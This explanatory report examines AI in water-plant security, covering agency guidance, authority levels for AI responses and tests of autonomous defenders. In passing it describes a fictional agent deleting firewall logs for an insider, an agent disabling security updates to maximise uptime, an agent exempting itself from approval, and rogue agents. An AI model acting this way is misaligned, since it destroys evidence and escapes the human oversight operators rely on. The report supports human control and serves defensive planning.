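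The danger grows when the model is part of an *agent*, software that plans and takes actions itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and five partners, gives a fictional example. A company lets an agent install updates on all its devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent does both, deleting the evidence.

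Staff may also lose skills, because technicians get less practice investigating alarms if a model explains every one. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. At the small water plant, technicians could occasionally measure the tank and write down their own explanation of an alarm before reading the model's. This would help them keep their skills and show the utility how often the model is wrong.

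### Local or cloud?

A cloud model is usually more capable than one a small utility could run itself, and the supplier maintains it. But during an intrusion, staff may need to disconnect the plant from the internet, which would cut off the model just when they want its help. The supplier can also withdraw a model, as happened with Mythos 5 in June.

A local model keeps working in both cases, and the data stay on site. But the utility has to buy the hardware, install updates and stop intruders from tampering with the model. A local open-weight model will also be some months behind the best closed ones. This lag probably matters less for explaining an alarm than for finding new flaws in software.

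Detectors that work on measurements are usually better run locally, since a method as light as PCA can work without sending readings to a data centre. CISA and its partners say that predictive models like these typically run close to the machinery, while language models typically run at the business levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection into the plant. A one-way link can enforce this. It also limits the model to giving advice, because the model cannot send anything back to the plant. A utility could therefore use a strong cloud model to interpret selected data while keeping on site any software that can issue commands.

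### The December 2025 principles

Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued this voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. Under its four principles, operators should understand AI's risks, decide whether AI suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning protection from physical harm. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice. An AI system should have its own identity in the logs, so investigators can tell its commands from an engineer's. The agencies are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

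They ask operators to find out where suppliers store plant data, who can see it and whether suppliers may train models on it. Contracts should settle these points. Operators should also ask whether a product can work without a continuous internet connection, and they should be able to switch off its AI features. A foreign supplier may have to obey its own government even when that conflicts with the plant's interests.

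Operators should set performance limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, and add such failures to their emergency procedures. Conventional automation is the more realistic fallback for many plants, because few practitioners think their processes could run by hand for more than two days. The small water plant already has a good fallback, because its PLC can run the pump without AI.

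The guidance leaves most numerical requirements to operators. Its worked example is a fictional generator whose AI system has to predict failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and use no more than 80% of the network's capacity. The agencies want erroneous alarms to be "rare" but set no rate, so a plant would still need to set its own limit. They also tell operators to consider whether an established technology would suffice. For a small utility worried about an overflowing tank, a float switch might be enough.

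The version history of the December principles for governing AI in OT lists only the original edition. The closest thing to an update is the May 2026 guidance on agents, which concerns IT systems and refers readers to those principles for OT. In the May guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want a person to approve actions where a mistake could have serious consequences, including system resets. They also want people to decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent that made that decision could exempt itself.

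### A ladder of authority

Suppose the 2.40 a.m. command to raise the pump's stopping depth to 3.9 metres triggers an alarm. An AI system allowed only to *advise* explains what the command would do. One that can *recommend an action* suggests disconnecting the workstation that sent the command, and the technician decides whether to do so. A system that can *act after approval* disconnects the workstation when the technician presses a button. A system that can *act alone* disconnects it and tells the technician afterwards.

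The same system can have different authority for different actions. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *F* the harm of acting on a false alarm, and *W* the extra harm an attacker does while the system waits for a person. Acting immediately is better on average when

*pW* > (1 − *p*)*F*

This assumes that prompt action prevents all of *W* and does no harm of its own during a real attack. If only 5% of alarms are real, prompt action is justified only when waiting during a real attack would be more than 19 times as harmful as acting on a false alarm. If an independent second check raises the share of real alarms to 82%, that threshold falls to about 0.22 times.

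The table applies this comparison to three actions at the small water plant. The water levels assume ordinary afternoon demand and a ten-minute wait.

| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Harm of waiting in a real attack | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a remote login | A contractor has to phone to get back in; the pump keeps running | The intruder may reach other devices | Act alone, for a limited time |
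| Isolate the PLC | The PLC keeps running the pump, but the operator screen loses its readings | The intruder may change settings or damage the PLC; the water may rise 33 cm or fall 17 cm | Act after approval |
| Stop the pump | The tank drains, and could be empty in two hours if the water was at 2 metres | The water may rise another 33 cm; the float switch still prevents an overflow | Recommend an action |

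*Blocking a remote login* is the best candidate for automatic action. If only 5% of alarms are real and each false alarm delays a contractor by ten minutes, there are 19 false alarms, or 190 minutes of delay, for every real intrusion. Blocking is worthwhile if acting immediately instead of waiting saves more than 190 minutes of work per intrusion, and cleaning up after an intruder usually takes far longer. But an attacker could trigger the block deliberately to lock out the contractor who might stop the attack, so the block should expire and staff need another way to restore access.

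*Isolating the PLC* means cutting its network connection. This is fairly safe here because the level sensor connects directly to the PLC. At a larger plant, a PLC may need readings from other controllers, so isolating it could halt production or leave the process unstable. Isolation also doesn't undo earlier changes. If the intruder has already raised the stopping depth to 3.9 metres, the isolated PLC will follow that setting until the float switch stops the pump. A less disruptive measure is to block commands that change settings while still letting readings reach the screen.

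Requiring approval works only if someone is available to give it. A utility with nobody on duty could let the system isolate the PLC if a request for approval goes unanswered for ten minutes and a second, independent check also points to an attack. Before allowing this, the utility should disconnect the PLC from the network during working hours to confirm that the pump still runs properly.

Stopping the pump could be what the attacker wants, for example if a forged high reading is hiding that the tank is draining. The technician should therefore check the tank's real depth before stopping the pump. Some chemical processes do need to stop within seconds, but the plant's safety instrumented system, rather than a language model, should stop them.

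### The argument for automatic response

The argument for automatic response is that attacks now take minutes, human approval takes longer, and an attack is much easier to contain early. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner of Booz Allen, 2026) makes this case with a simulated intrusion on an office network. It reports that an autonomous attacking system gained full control of the network's accounts and computers in six minutes, while a traditional security team needed 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval.

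Booz Allen did this research for Vellox Striker, its own product for simulating AI attackers, and also sells security services, so it benefits if the comparison alarms customers. The test is weak evidence about pumps, because taking over an office network is different from manipulating a physical process. But the 16-minute run in Booz Allen's industrial laboratory suggests that slow approval could be a problem at plants too.

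Real attackers are also using this kind of automation. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, reports numerous US incidents involving tools that use AI agents to carry out stages of an attack. The victims include critical infrastructure organisations, though CISA does not say that any attacker reached a control system. According to CISA, the tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not introduce new techniques.

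Under Medairy and Turner's scheme, software would quarantine suspicious files by itself but revoke a login only after one person confirmed. People would make high-risk decisions, following a plan written in advance. The scheme is more cautious about logins than the table above. Requiring confirmation makes sense at a company with security staff on duty all night, but a small utility with no one on duty overnight would have to wait until someone was available.

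CISA's alert recommends naming in advance the people who may take approved and tested containment actions. That might save much of the 45 minutes, since some of that time is presumably spent passing the alert between people. A technician authorized to disconnect a workstation could do it in two minutes without calling an incident commander.

### The argument for a human decision

The case for human control is strongest when an action has physical effects. Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues argue in *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* that a fully autonomous response may be faster but often lacks the context that critical infrastructure requires. At the water plant, a technician may know that a fire crew is about to draw water or that the second pump is dismantled in the workshop, but an AI system can use such facts only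 if someone has recorded them.

Physical processes also often leave time for a decision. An attacker may take over a network in six minutes, but the pump needs 51 minutes to raise the water from 2 metres to the float switch. A utility can therefore block a login immediately and still ask a person for approval before changing how the pump runs. This argument for human approval is much weaker for a power grid, where an attacker can open a breaker and cut off customers at once.

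Rodiles Delgado and colleagues tested agents that examine a simulated group of small nuclear reactors, find weaknesses and propose repairs. The agents could only read data unless someone authorised more. With three reactors, Claude Opus 4.1 took just under two minutes and met all the researchers' requirements in 91% of sessions. Claude Haiku 3.5 was faster, at 39 seconds, but succeeded in only 72%. Each setup had 25 sessions, and 91% of 25 is not a whole number, so these rates are approximate at best. Both models are old, and current ones might do better.

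Two minutes of analysis would leave a person plenty of time to decide what to do about the water tank. But the researchers did not test how the system affects human workload, although their design depends on people making the final decisions. A technician woken at 2.40 with a confident recommendation may simply approve it without assessing it, and the human check would then only add delay. The approval screen should show evidence from outside the AI system, such as readings from the pump's separate electricity meter, and staff should practise rejecting bad recommendations.

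### Tests of autonomous defenders

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an autonomous defender for a software replica of a plant with two water tanks, two operator screens, an engineering workstation and two PLCs. The simulated attacker starts in the office network and tries to tamper with the tanks. Every 30 seconds, the defender receives only the number of messages that have passed between parts of the network. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything.

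The defender learned by trial and error in a simulation, trying to keep a running penalty low. Each period with a corrupted tank added 10 points to the penalty. Resetting a tank's process added 3, resetting a computer added 2, and resetting everything added 12. An intruder's progress on a computer also added up to 3.5 points per period.

These penalties largely determine how readily a defender acts. One simple rule in the comparison resets a tank's process when the expected penalty from corruption exceeds the penalty for resetting, which happens when the probability of tampering is above 30%. If the penalty for resetting were 8 points, that threshold would rise to 80%. A utility would therefore have to decide how much disruption a reset causes before it could judge how well a defender performs.

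Against three kinds of attacker, the best version did nearly as well as a defender that could see everything the attacker did. Its penalties were higher on the replica than in the simulation where it had trained, as Le and Stadler expected. The results are total penalties, so they do not show how many resets were unnecessary.

This is promising evidence that software can choose sensible responses from limited information, but it is not enough to justify letting the defender act on a real plant. Le and Stadler have not yet included operational safety, and they assume each action takes effect immediately. A real PLC might restart slowly or come back with the wrong settings. The defender's only active measures are resets, which ASD's ACSC and its partners want a person to approve. Le and Stadler plan to test their method on an industrial testbed next.

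In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), some defensive actions switched machines off, and simulated users undid them by switching the machines back on. Plant staff might do the same if an unexplained shutdown stopped their work. The researchers also compared their defenders with one that never acted, which is hard to beat when no attack is under way. Any trial at a plant should include the same comparison, because the plant will not be under attack most of the time.

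### Before an agent acts alone

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under specified conditions. It proposes letting a defensive agent act only if its actions have fixed limits, a person can interrupt them, the organisation can reverse them, and records show what happened. Blocking a login for an hour can meet all four conditions, but stopping a town's water pump may not be reversible, because restarting it does not undo the hours the town went without water.

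Fixed limits matter because an agent may technically achieve its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. A utility should therefore enforce an agent's limits outside the agent, for example with a firewall that blocks all pump commands from it. The utility also needs a plan for an agent that misbehaves. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST, CISA and NSA have published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from such incidents.

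The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the military, is dividing its networks before adding AI. Humphrey, in *Cyber Digital Twin-Informed Zero Trust Architecture*, reports that the agency has restricted which devices can communicate in its older control systems without disrupting operations. An intruder in a less important zone can no longer reach the main controllers. The agency plans to add AI detection and automatic rule changes in later phases. Humphrey also wants plant staff to have a clear way to report legitimate traffic that the rules might block. The small water plant could follow the same order, starting with a firewall that enforces its permitted list for changes to the PLC's settings. The firewall would apply the list immediately, even at 2.40 in the morning, without a model or anyone's approval.
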